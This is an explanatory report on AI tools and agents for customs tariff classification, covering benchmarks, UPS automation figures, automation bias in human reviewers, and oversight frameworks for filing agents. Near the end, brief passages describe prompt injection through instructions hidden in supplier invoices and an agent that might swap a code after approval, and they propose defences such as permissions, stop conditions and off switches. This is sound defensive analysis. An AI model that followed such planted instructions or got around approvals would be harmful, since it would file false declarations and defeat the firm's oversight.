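The vendor Harmonize.ai reports a far higher score on full ten-digit tariff codes. According to its *Evidence & Methodology*, its system correctly classified 193 of 200 products from the ATLAS benchmark (96.5%) in January 2026. ATLAS consists of CBP rulings, and the system searches an index of 73,962 CBP rulings, so it could have looked up the answers if the index contained the test rulings. Harmonize.ai says it used controls to prevent inflated results. Looking up a ruling is a good way to classify a product that has one, but a score achieved that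 way would be weak evidence of accuracy on products CBP has never ruled on.

### When the answer key is wrong

The experts' answers for the 632 products may contain many mistakes, which would make benchmark scores based on them less reliable. Zhang and colleagues examined the 226 products on which their system disagreed with the published six-digit code. Another AI model judged each case against the tariff's rules, and a person trained in customs classification then confirmed or overruled its judgment.

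| Result of the audit | Products |
|---|---|
| The rules favoured the system's code | 96 |
| The rules favoured the published code | 34 |
| Professionals could reasonably disagree | 83 |
| The description or the published code was faulty | 13 |

In one faulty case, the answer key classified denim jeans as knitted trousers, although denim is woven. In another, it placed a self-adhesive plastic film for phone screens in a catch-all category for plastic articles, although the tariff has a heading for self-adhesive plastic film.

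The audit suggests the system did better than 64.2%, though not by as much as the paper claims. The system matched the key on 406 products. If the 96 system codes the audit favoured and the 13 faulty cases also count as correct, the total is 515, or 81.5%. The paper gives about 85.8%, which doesn't follow from its own counts. Even 81.5% may be too high, because the team audited only the disagreements, and some of the 406 matches could be mistakes that the system and the experts share.

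The 95% human score is in doubt for the same reason. Lan and colleagues had another expert recode a tenth of the products and found only 2% disagreement. But if 96 of the 632 answers (about 15%) are wrong, experts who matched the key 95% of the time must have repeated most of its errors. Experts may therefore be less accurate than the benchmark implies, and AI systems may be more accurate.

Better models will not resolve the 83 debatable cases, which include a halter-neck bodysuit that countries classify differently. For such goods, an importer needs a ruling from the customs authority, since no software can determine which view customs officers will take.

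*Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (2026) used no expert answers. Its data are cargo descriptions from the port of Busan in South Korea, where the terminal does not have the goods' tariff codes, so the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generate the codes. A high score on these data shows that a small model's codes match Gemini's. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model in the same family, got only 59% of the six-digit codes right on the marketplace products.

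### Scores for reading documents

A declaration also needs quantities, prices, weights and names, which software has to extract from invoices and packing lists. *CogniLife* (2026) reports scores for 52 such customs tasks, with three runs of each, and details the scoring for one of them. That task's score covers 389 fields and leaves out another 545. It includes the tariff code for only one of the 44 items in the documents, so a system could get full marks with the other 43 codes wrong.

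The paper warns that a high score does not show that the system completed the job. The score also weights all fields equally, so a misspelt address lowers it as much as a wrong price. If the software read the invoice for the jackets as $5,000 instead of $50,000, the score would hardly change, but the clothing firm would declare a tenth of their value.

### UPS and 112,000 packages a day

UPS provides the best-documented case of AI in daily customs work. On 29 August 2025 the United States ended duty-free entry for packages worth $800 or less, and UPS, which acts as a customs broker for many of the packages it carries, had far more customs entries to file. Its chief executive, Carol Tomé, gave the figures on an earnings call that October, as Supply Chain Dive reported. The package numbers below are calculated from her percentages.

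| | March 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packages a day | 13,000 | 112,000 |
| Share cleared without manual intervention | 21% | 90% |
| Packages cleared without manual intervention | About 2,700 | About 100,800 |
| Packages that needed manual handling | About 10,300 | About 11,200 |

UPS staff had about 9% more packages to handle each day than before, even though the share processed automatically had more than quadrupled. Without that increase in automation, they would have had to handle about 88,500 a day, and few brokers could have hired and trained enough people in six months to handle that many.

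It is hard to tell how much of this was due to agentic AI. Tomé said UPS had integrated agentic AI into its customs brokerage to manage the volume and complexity. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), she also said UPS had upgraded its shipping systems to capture the extra data CBP requires. Even a fixed script can fill in many declarations if the sender provides complete data. UPS did not say how many packages an agent handled, or whether any agent chose its own steps.

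The mix of packages also changed. The March count included only packages that did not qualify for the exemption, while most of September's were probably cheap goods that had previously come in duty-free. If UPS had still cleared only 21% of the original 13,000 automatically, it would have reached 90% overall by clearing 99% of the additional 99,000. That is an extreme assumption, and UPS probably did improve on the older kind of package too, but the two percentages alone aren't enough to work out by how much.

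It is also unclear what counts as manual intervention. PYMNTS's *UPS Automates 90% of Daily Customs Clearances With AI Agents* describes the automated packages as needing "no human review", which is a stronger claim than Tomé's. A package could clear without manual intervention even if a person reviewed part of the work, for example if a broker had approved the product's code months earlier or checked a sample of entries afterwards.

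### A cleared package can have a wrong code

The UPS figures don't show whether the declarations were correct, which is their largest gap. If one in 50 of the automatic declarations had a valid but wrong code, UPS would send CBP about 2,000 incorrect declarations a day and its clearance rate would still be 90%. Those packages would count as successes even if customers were billed too much duty.

UPS automated 90% of its clearances in the same year that the best agent in a benchmark found fewer than half of the codes. The gap is partly due to how success was counted, since UPS counted packages that got through customs, while the benchmark counted a code as right only if every digit matched an expert's answer.

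UPS also has advantages that the tested agents lacked. A carrier can take a code from the sender, or reuse one that a broker has already checked for the same product. The benchmark, by contrast, excluded products that closely resembled others in the set. UPS may therefore make far fewer mistakes than the tested agents, but this is a guess because neither UPS nor CBP has published an error rate.

To find out how reliable automatic clearance is, experts would need to classify a random sample of the cleared packages without seeing the declared codes. The sample should also record the duty, because a wrong code can change it by $5,000 or not at all.

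### Packages that did not clear

The remaining 10% of packages caused trouble. In an Atlanta Journal-Constitution report carried by The Spokesman-Review in November 2025, a UPS executive said of these packages that "where they needed some help, they really needed some help." The chief financial officer, Brian Dykes, said UPS was automatically clearing 97% of air packages and 93% of ground packages, which still left thousands a day needing follow-up. At September's volume, those rates would leave about 3,400 to 7,800 packages a day.

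Some packages got stuck because information was missing. In Fox Business' *UPS may begin disposing of imported packages over customs issues*, UPS said it could return such a package at the sender's expense. If the customer did not respond and the package could not clear, UPS could dispose of it, which it said complied with US customs rules. The company said it had contacted customers more than three times per package and helped them fill gaps in the information customs required. It said about 90% of packages cleared on the day of entry.

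The share of UPS packages that clear customs on the first day has since risen to 97%, according to a June 2026 press release from the company. This figure measures speed, whereas the 90% UPS reported in September was the share of packages cleared without manual intervention. A package can clear on the first day because an employee fixed its paperwork that morning, or clear a week late without anyone touching it, so comparing the two figures could overstate or understate the progress of automation.

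Better classification would not have released a package whose sender had not said what the goods were made of. Software could help by noticing the missing information and asking for it, though a customer who ignores three messages from UPS may ignore the software too. *Knowing When to Ask*, from Amazon's research arm, tests an agent that asks such questions on the US tariff, which it treats as a tree with more than 30,000 branching points. One of its measures is how often the agent's next step is on the correct path after it has asked for help. This rewards useful questions, such as what the jackets are made of, over questions about their colour.

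### Working systems, trials and adoption

Few other companies have published figures as detailed as UPS's. Amazon offers postal operators a product called PreDepart, which calculates and collects duty before shipment. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says it recommends a tariff code within seconds and removes "the guesswork and inconsistency of manual classification". This describes what the product is meant to do, so a buyer would still need to test the codes' accuracy on its own goods.

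Zhang and colleagues describe their workflow as a production-grade system that has gone through several releases, but they do not say how many declarations it has handled. They also cite a tool that researchers developed with the Korea Customs Service, which finds earlier rulings to support its suggestions. Across 925 difficult subheadings, the right code was among the tool's top three suggestions 93.9% of the time, and 32 experts took part in a user study. This score for an assistive tool can't be compared with one for an agent that files a single code.

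Other projects are at an earlier stage. The agents Microsoft built with three banks were a proof of concept, and IAPS has only recommended that the US export control agency start a pilot.

Governments have also been slow to adopt AI. ESCAP and the Asian Development Bank found that implementation of AI in trade facilitation was below 15% in the economies they surveyed. Similarly, about a tenth of customs administrations in the World Customs Organization's 2024 survey had fully adopted it. The surveys asked different questions, and neither measures how many declarations AI helps to prepare. Private firms can adopt AI much faster than the authorities they file with, so a customs office that uses no AI may already receive many declarations written by AI.

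## Does human review make assistive tools safe?

An assistive tool that suggests the wrong code for the jackets does harm only if somebody accepts the suggestion. AI systems still get many tariff codes wrong, so the tool's safety depends heavily on the person who reviews its suggestions. Customs and trade bodies have proposed several ways to help reviewers find the errors, but experiments in other professions suggest that reviewers will still miss many.

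### Suggestions that a reviewer can check

People who write about AI policy call this arrangement a "human in the loop". The World Customs Organization (WCO) report *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Customs* (2025) recommends it to customs administrations, although the report does not necessarily reflect the WCO's official position. Officers would check the software's recommendations against the law, add context that it lacks, and give traders reasons for decisions. Their corrections could also help retrain the software. The report recommends an integrity policy alongside this review, because an officer who can overrule the software could do so corruptly.

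The WCO report presents human review as a remedy for opaque software, but an officer who can't see why the software picked a code can only explain why she agreed with it. Her explanation is valuable if she worked through the tariff herself, but much less so if she accepted the code and then looked for a justification.

US-PECC favours classification assistants that retrieve tariff notes and earlier rulings, explain the possible codes and leave the final decision to human review. For the jackets, the assistant might show the wording of the heading, the legal note on mixed fibres and a ruling on a similar garment, so that a clerk could check whether the note supports the code. US-PECC reports that vendors increasingly build such citations into their products, but that the feature is not yet standard.

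A genuine citation can still mislead. If an invoice for polyester jackets omits the fibre content and the tool treats them as cotton, it may quote the correct note for cotton jackets. The screen therefore also needs to show where each fact about the goods came from and which facts are missing.

A demonstration by Aslett, Cantens and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Compliance Risk Analysis*, shows how a clear answer can hide a mistake. They connected several AI agents to a customs database and asked which company was the largest importer of palm oil (heading 1511). One agent wrote a query that ranked companies by the exporter's name instead of the importer's, and another reported the top result as the largest importer. The explanation of the query mentioned exporters, so a careful reader could have caught the mistake, but someone who read only the final answer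 could not. Aslett and colleagues point out that human analysts could easily make the same mistake.

A technical note that the International Monetary Fund published without adopting its views covers the analysis of compliance risks, not tariff classification. Under its proposal, analysts would be accountable for any decision that AI influences and would have to be able to explain which procedures they applied, why those procedures are defensible and how the AI works.

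A broker could apply this by asking clerks to record why they accepted a code. A useful entry would name the document that gives the fibre content and the tariff note that applies, which a clerk can't do without opening both. A drop-down menu with the option "agree with suggestion" would produce a record without requiring any check. But writing 1,000 reasons at 20 seconds each would take more than five and a half hours, so a busy broker might ask for them only when a product is new or its code has changed.

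### Tests before and after launch

US-PECC recommends that systems be validated before use, monitored afterwards and open to audit. It suggests sandboxes, controlled trials in which an authority tests a tool on real trade data without letting it make legally important decisions alone. Such a trial could test whether AI explains classifications correctly, while people still decide on duties, penalties and the release of goods.

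Limited tools are easier to validate. US-PECC gives the example of Singapore's AI-powered Product Code Checker, which helps businesses find codes from product descriptions; they can still seek an official ruling when the result is uncertain. Aslett and colleagues also advise administrations to start with a few specific uses whose risks they have assessed, and to expand the ones that work.

A broker could test a new tool on its own past entries, using codes that a specialist has confirmed. The test should include bad invoices. US-PECC warns that vague descriptions, inconsistent supplier names and outdated classification tables can make automation produce wrong decisions faster.

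Testing the software alone doesn't show how many errors will reach customs, because that also depends on the reviewer. A better trial would count the errors that remain after clerks review the tool's suggestions at their normal working speed.

A tool's performance can also decline after launch, for example when the importer starts buying different goods. US-PECC recommends periodic reviews of accuracy, changes in the data, false alarms, missed problems, security incidents and complaints from traders. It also recommends that authorities change, suspend or retire "zombie systems", its term for tools that no longer work well.

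The WCO report also proposes routine checks of the software's output and regular audits by internal teams or independent outside experts. These are mainly meant to find bias against particular traders, countries or goods, but an auditor could check tariff codes in the same way. The auditor should not be the clerk who approved the entries, since the clerk might repeat a misjudgement. Some administrations may lack the staff or systems for this work. In May, delegates to the WCO's technical committee discussed tools for assessing how ready an administration is to adopt AI (WCO, 2026).

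### One reviewer and 1,000 declarations

Suppose one reviewer has to check 1,000 declarations in an eight-hour day without a break. That allows about 29 seconds for each. If 3% of the suggested codes are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of those, she corrects 18 errors and misses 12.

The calculation is:

errors that pass = declarations × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer notices and corrects. It matters as much as the tool's accuracy, as the following invented cases show.

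| Case | Wrong suggestions | Catch rate | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original day | 30 | 60% | 12 |
| The reviewer is tired | 30 | 40% | 18 |
| A better tool, with equally careful review | 15 | 60% | 6 |
| A better tool, with a reviewer who trusts it too much | 15 | 20% | 12 |

In the last case, the firm's new tool makes half as many mistakes, but the firm is no better off because the reviewer has become less careful. The firm might not notice, because she would now correct only three codes a day, which could look like proof that the tool is excellent.

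A reviewer can also add errors. If she wrongly changes 1% of the 970 correct codes on the original day, she creates about ten new mistakes, so about 22 wrong declarations go out in total.

Proper checking may take far longer than 29 seconds. Checking 1,000 declarations at five minutes each would take more than ten people a full working day, and the firm would lose much of the time it bought the tool to save.

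Many systems therefore send people only the doubtful cases. In a case study in US-PECC's report, the software company Mely.AI describes a document system in which people review exceptions and low-confidence results. Suppose such a system picks 100 of the 1,000 declarations, so the reviewer has almost five minutes for each and now catches 90% of the errors she sees. If those 100 contain 20 of the day's 30 errors, she catches 18 and 12 still pass, the same as before. Selecting cases improves the result only if the 100 declarations contain more than 20 of the errors. The system would not send her the jackets if it gave "cotton" a high confidence score.

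An independent sample can measure how many errors get past the reviewer, but it is a poor way to catch them each day. If an auditor checks 50 of the 1,000 declarations reviewed each day, the sample will contain none of the 12 remaining errors on more than half of all days. Over 20 days, the auditor would check 1,000 declarations and find about 12 errors. Since the reviewer corrects 18 errors per 1,000 declarations, this suggests a catch rate of 60%, though with a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

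### Experiments on automation bias

The 60% catch rate is invented, and experiments on automation bias suggest it could be too high. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers usually test for it by giving people some suggestions that are deliberately wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors had been trained in AI, including how to evaluate its output, and they could use ordinary medical resources as well as recommendations from ChatGPT. Half received the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. The first group scored about 85% on average and the second about 73%. The doctors were free not to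 consult the recommendations, but neither this freedom nor their training fully protected them from the errors.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that looks more like tariff classification, since participants chose a category from a fixed scale. They asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays, each shown with a suggested grade that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced chose the right grade only 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right.

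People may also fail to notice that their work has got worse. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. A broker therefore can't measure the quality of review by asking clerks how carefully they check.

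These results don't give a catch rate for customs. The researchers planted errors in between a quarter and a half of the suggestions, far above the 3% in the example. People might check less carefully when errors are rarer, so the catch rate in daily work could be lower than in an experiment. It could also be higher, since a clerk who has classified the same firm's jackets for years may spot an unfamiliar code immediately.

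The value of review also depends on how good the reviewer is compared with the software. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. Specialists still seem to be better than software at full ten-digit codes, which favours review by a specialist. The case for review by a hurried generalist is weaker and will weaken further as the tools improve.

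### How often people approve without reading

Usage data from AI agents show how people behave outside experiments. Anthropic's figures show how often users of its programming agent turned off manual approval, but not how carefully the other users read what they approved.

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked programmers who use AI agents how often they approved seven types of action, such as running risky commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. They kept 203 responses after removing those that were incomplete, duplicated, rushed or suspicious. About 64% of these respondents often approved at least one type without close review.

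Programmers who carefully reviewed their agents' code were not clearly more careful about approving the agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of other programmers, a difference that could be due to chance. A customs clerk might likewise study a suggested tariff code closely and then approve the origin, value or quantity without checking it.

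Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the programmers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The finding is a reason for brokers not to rely on an awareness course alone, though it does not show that warnings cause carelessness.

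Programmers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, less often approved four risky types of action without reading them. A customs tool could similarly highlight when the latest jacket entry has a different tariff code or fibre content from the last one a specialist approved. This would help reviewers notice changes, but not a tariff code that was wrong from the start.

The survey relies on programmers' own reports, and its sample was not representative. People who review documents all day would recognize the programmers' complaints. More than half found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code. Most said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least half of the listed supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

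Reviewers can intervene less without being neglectful. Anthropic found that its own staff stepped in 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they may have had less to correct. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without necessarily approving every action. This is difficult for an importer because a wrong tariff code looks much like a right one, and nothing on the screen shows when to intervene.

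### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, believes that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they struggle to judge an algorithm's output and often override it in the wrong cases.

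In Green's view, the policies also make matters worse by creating a false sense of security. An agency can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and so adopt a system it might otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, that official can be blamed, although managers chose the system and a vendor built it. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the justification and evidence.

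His argument fits the customs authority that gave the jackets a high risk score. If an officer confirms hundreds of such scores in an hour, the authority can describe each inspection as a human decision while the importer pays for the delay. The argument fits an importer's own classification tool less well. If its review fails, the importer owes the missing duty and may pay a penalty, so it has a reason to check whether the review works. A vendor has less reason to check, because it can advertise that a person always decides and leave the customer to pay for the 12 missed errors.

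Defenders of human review can reply that Green's evidence counts only against bad review. People do catch errors when they have enough time, the right information and the authority to act. The reviewer with 29 seconds lacks time, and a clerk who sees a code but not the fibre content lacks information. If a manager judges her by the number of entries she completes, she may also lack the practical authority to hold one back while she asks the factory about the cloth.

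*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) offers ways to check these conditions. It notes that how well human approval works varies with workload, interface design, familiarity and time. The paper recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and checking the quality of a sample of reviews. It also suggests planting realistic errors among the proposals, with a safeguard to stop them from taking effect.

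A firm can measure a reviewer's catch rate directly by planting errors, because it knows how many it planted. If the reviewer catches 60 out of 100, her true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. The result can mislead if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. A reviewer who notices every jacket coded as a bicycle may still miss a cotton jacket coded as polyester.

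This reply overlaps with much of Green's argument, since both require an organisation to prove that its review is effective. They differ mainly on timing, because Green wants the evidence before the system goes into use, while many firms would launch the tool and measure how well the review works later. A trial with planted errors could provide early evidence at little cost.

The firm can also use the result to decide what to change. Suppose it wants no more than five wrong codes per 1,000 declarations to get through. If the tool is wrong 3% of the time, the reviewer would have to catch at least 25 of the 30 errors, or about 83%. If the trial shows that she catches 60%, the firm could give her fewer declarations or better information and test her again. Otherwise it would need a tool that is wrong no more than 1.25% of the time, and she would have to stay just as careful when using it.

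## What oversight is proposed for AI agents?

An AI agent with access to the filing system can send an entry to customs without showing it to anyone, whereas a clerk using an assistive tool has the entry in front of her before it is filed, even if she accepts a wrong code. US-PECC, ESCAP and Singapore's IMDA have each proposed limits on what agents may do, to reduce reliance on hurried reviewers. All three want people to remain accountable, but they would give different answers to an importer that wants an agent to file the entry for the jackets.

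### Stages, pilots and checkpoints

US-PECC wants Pacific economies to adopt AI for trade in a fixed order: reliable data, analytics, decision support, assisted automation and then controlled agents. Agents would get more autonomy only where the law and operating experience justify it. To qualify, an agent would need validation, a limited scope, auditable records and evidence from real work. Low-risk administrative tasks could move ahead sooner, but accountable people would still make the "legally determinative" decisions.

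In the first stage, the clothing firm might use no AI and only agree with the factory that every invoice will state the fibre content. Later the firm could add a tool that suggests codes, and then software that fills in the form once a clerk has chosen a code. It would wait until after that to try an agent that plans its own work, for example by asking the factory for a missing detail before drafting the entry.

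US-PECC does not specify how much evidence an agent needs to move to the next stage, but a simple statistical rule gives a rough idea. If a specialist checks 300 randomly chosen entries and finds no errors, the firm can be about 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 1%. This assumes that the entries are independent tests. If all 300 are for the same jackets, they show only that the agent can repeat one correct code and are poor evidence of how it would classify a new coat. The firm should count the different products the agent has classified as well as its entries.

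The phrase "legally determinative" is also ambiguous. A customs authority's refusal to release goods clearly fits. An importer's entry binds the importer, but CBP sets the final duty, so it is unclear whether an agent that files the entry has made a legally determinative decision.

ESCAP advises governments to keep investing in decision-support AI and to pilot agents only in low-risk administrative workflows where actions are reversible and a person must approve them. Approval alone would not make an irreversible action suitable for a pilot. Drafting declarations and reconciling status updates from several agencies fit these conditions well.

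ESCAP's own article mentions a drawback of mandatory approval. Guidance from the World Customs Organization and the International Monetary Fund links less human contact at borders with less corruption, and each approval an official must give adds back some of that contact. This matters less for an importer's own AI agent, because the approver works for the importer.

IMDA published its framework in January 2026 and revised it in May and June after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework offers guidance to organisations in any sector. Before running an agent, a firm considers how much harm the agent could do and how likely that is, given its access to data and outside systems, its autonomy, the complexity of the task and whether anyone could undo its actions. The firm may find that a fixed workflow suits the task better.

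The firm then gives the agent only the tools and data it needs. IMDA prefers limits built into the system to instructions in a prompt. Withholding access to the filing system prevents an agent from filing, which an instruction might fail to do.

IMDA proposes that people approve an agent's actions at "significant checkpoints", which can include high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any other points that users choose. Its examples of high-stakes actions include those that may trigger liability, as a customs entry can. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale, and it recommends monitoring approvers for signs of automation bias.

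In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, which automates business software, sorted its internal IT requests this way. It scored each type of request by the harm a mistake would cause, whether someone could undo the mistake, and whether a person could realistically review the agent's work. The agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A customs broker would probably let an agent handle a much smaller share of tasks alone, because a mistake in a filing usually does more harm than a mistake in a password reset.

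Singapore is still developing its approach. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the digital ministry (MDDI) called the framework's first version a living document and promised guidelines for testing agents. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that a starter kit for such tests followed in October. The kit checks the tools an agent uses, the data it reads and the decisions it makes. The government said the same month that it was reviewing its frameworks again, CNA reported in *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

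### How far can a filed declaration be undone?

ESCAP's conditions and IMDA's checkpoints both depend on whether an action is reversible. IMDA notes that a change can be hard to reverse if it triggers further obligations, as a contract or a sale does. A customs entry also creates obligations, though the importer can correct some of the information in it.

In the United States, a post-summary correction or a protest can fix an error in the duty, but neither erases the first filing or settles whether the firm was negligent. They also can't bring back jackets already sold, which matters if the mistake concerned a permit or a safety rule and not just the duty.

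In the EU, the Union Customs Code lets a declarant apply to amend a declaration, but generally not after the authority has announced an examination, found the error itself or released the goods. After release, the authority can still allow an amendment for up to three years after accepting the declaration, so that the declarant can meet its obligations. Withdrawing the whole declaration is harder, because the authority can invalidate it only in certain cases, such as when the goods are about to enter a different customs procedure, and usually not after releasing them. If an automated system releases the jackets within seconds, an agent that notices its mistake a minute later may have to rely on the stricter post-release rules.

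The money is therefore easier to put right than the filing itself.

The table applies the three proposals to the jackets. None of them discusses this exact case, so the answers are interpretations.

| What the agent does | US-PECC | ESCAP | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares a draft entry | Allowed, with an audit trail | Allowed, if a person must approve the result | Allowed, with access only to what it needs |
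| Files after a person approves the entry | Allowed for a controlled agent | Doubtful, because a filing is hard to undo | Allowed |
| Files without approval of each entry | Only after good evidence, and not if filing is "legally determinative" | Not allowed | Left to the firm's judgment, but liability is a reason to require approval |

ESCAP's proposal is the clearest, but it would keep agents out of the step where UPS and other large filers would benefit most from them. IMDA's framework is the most practical for a private firm, but a firm that misjudges its own risks could follow it and still let an agent file too much.

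### A permission scheme for the jackets

Suppose the clothing firm, which files on its own account and so needs no broker's licence, wants an agent to handle its jacket imports. The hypothetical scheme below uses IMDA's method of restricting access first, then adding approvals where a mistake would be costly.

| Task | The agent may do alone | A person must approve | The system blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
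| Read | Jacket invoices, packing lists, tariff notes and past jacket entries | Records of other products | Payroll, bank details and unrelated email |
| Draft | An entry in a workspace with no link to CBP | A code that the firm's specialist has not approved for this product | Changes to the list of approved codes |
| Send | A standard question to the factory | Each entry to CBP | Messages to any address or system not on the firm's list |
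| Amend | Its own drafts | Any correction to a filed entry | Deleting or overwriting earlier versions |

The separate workspace lets the agent try several codes without asking permission each time. When GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced programming agents, it similarly reduced the burden on approvers by letting the agents run some commands freely in an isolated environment.

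The firm should give the agent its own account in the filing system rather than a clerk's password. The agent then has only the permissions in the table, and the firm can tell from the log whether the agent or the clerk sent an entry. Singapore's financial regulator has warned against password sharing in banking, where some customers give their login details to personal agents. Its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said there was not enough assurance that this was safe (Tan, 2026, *MAS to develop ‘Know Your Agent’ protocol for customer agents*).

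Each approval should cover only one entry, exactly as the approver saw it. Otherwise the agent could get approval for an entry at 14% duty, then change the code and file the entry at 4%. The filing program can prevent this by cancelling the approval whenever a field changes. IMDA recommends that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, so the approver might see the proposed code, the last approved code, the difference in duty and the document that gives the fibre content.

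Amendments need as much care as first filings. An agent that misclassifies cotton jackets as polyester could wrongly amend 200 accurate entries in a few minutes. Even when the agent is right, the timing of a disclosure can affect the penalty. The agent can prepare the new figures, but a manager, perhaps with a lawyer, should decide what to send and when.

After a successful trial, the firm might let the agent file repeat entries without individual approval. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, uses a similar arrangement for its payroll. Its human resources director authorises each monthly run, names the records the agent may read and caps the total payment. Secure hardware outside the agent blocks any action beyond those limits.

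A customs version could cover one style of jacket from one factory, at the 14% rate, for one week and no more than five entries. If each wrong code cost $5,000 and a specialist checked the entries at the end of the week, the shortfall before the check would be at most $25,000. This stage would break ESCAP's rule on mandatory approval. It would also have to restart if the vendor replaced the underlying model, because IMDA suggests a full review after a change of that size and the earlier tests would have been run on a different system.

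### When the agent must stop, and who can stop it

The agent should stop and pass the entry to a person in any of these cases:

- A required document is missing or expired, or contradicts another document.
- The product, the factory or the fibre content is new.
- The value or duty rate differs from the last approved entry by more than a set amount.
- A document contains instructions aimed at the software, which may be an attempt to manipulate it.
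- The agent has failed at the same step three times.
- Nobody with authority to approve the entry is available.

The limit of three attempts comes from another IMDA case study, about an agent Cyber Sierra built to answer security questionnaires. The system ends the run if the answers still fail two kinds of check after three rounds. In customs work, such a limit would stop an agent from continuing to search for an argument to support a tariff code it had already chosen.

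The last case in the list follows IMDA's advice to deny an action by default when supervisors are unreachable, so if the office is closed, the jackets' entry waits until morning. The 30-minute draft has the opposite default and goes to customs unless someone objects.

Waiting is risky when the filing deadline is close, so the firm needs someone who can finish an entry by hand. That person may be hard to find if the agent has done all the work for two years. IMDA warns that staff can lose basic operational knowledge as agents take over their work, and recommends training to preserve it.

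Several people should be able to halt the agent in different ways. Any clerk could hold a single entry. The customs manager could suspend all filing, and the IT staff could cut the agent's connection to CBP's system. If a licensed broker ran the agent, the broker's duty to supervise would be a good reason to give its licensed staff these powers too.

The off switch has to work from outside the agent. Removing the agent's filing access is more reliable than sending it a message to stop, which it might misread or not process until it finishes its current task. The firm should also test the controls before launch by having the agent attempt a forbidden filing, as IMDA recommends for agents in general.

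### Could customs check who authorised an agent?

The customs authority that receives an entry cannot see the importer's internal limits. Jasmin Lau, a Singapore minister, told parliament in November that confidence in agents depends on knowing who an agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) proposes using digital credentials to answer these questions. Its chief executive argues in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* (Kech, 2026) that the law on responsibility is mostly mature but proof is missing.

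A case study in US-PECC's report applies the idea to trade, and GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) gives a more detailed design for payments. Put together, they suggest the following procedure for the jackets:

1. The clothing firm obtains a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that leads to checked information about its legal status and ownership. This typically costs less than $100 a year.
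2. The firm gets a digital version of the code that computers can verify, and its customs manager gets a credential that proves her role there.
3. The manager issues a mandate to the agent. It states what the agent may do, the limits and the dates. The case study's example is permission to "submit customs declarations for shipments under USD 50,000".
4. The agent prepares the entry, attaches the chain of credentials and signs everything with its own cryptographic key.
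5. The authority's computer checks the signature and traces the chain from the agent to the manager, the firm and finally GLEIF. It confirms that nobody has revoked a link and compares the entry with the mandate.
6. If everything matches, the authority processes the entry as usual and keeps the signed record.

The example mandate would block the jackets because they are worth exactly $50,000, which is not under the limit. But if the agent misread the invoice as $5,000, the entry would pass, because the check compares the declaration with the mandate and not with the goods themselves. A limit on each shipment also does not limit the total, since 200 shipments worth $49,000 each would all comply and add up to $9.8 million.

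GLEIF separates what a credential fixes in advance from what a system must check when the agent acts. The mandate can state a limit, but the amount the agent has used changes with every filing. The manager may also have withdrawn the mandate. If the customs authority relies on an hour-old copy of the revocation records, it could accept an entry from an agent whose mandate was withdrawn 50 minutes ago. GLEIF leaves open how old such data may be and who bears the risk until it is updated.

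The design also lacks an agreed format for the mandate and a standard way for a receiving system to check it. GLEIF has not decided whether an agent may pass its authority to another agent. If a broker were involved, customs would need proof that the clothing firm had authorised the broker and that the broker had authorised the agent.

The credential would not stop anyone from manipulating the agent. A dishonest supplier could hide instructions in an invoice, and the agent might follow them while holding a valid mandate. US-PECC's case study acknowledges this and says the credential would at least show whose agent it was. It suggests adding a check, which a few companies are developing, on whether the agent behaved as its owner declared.

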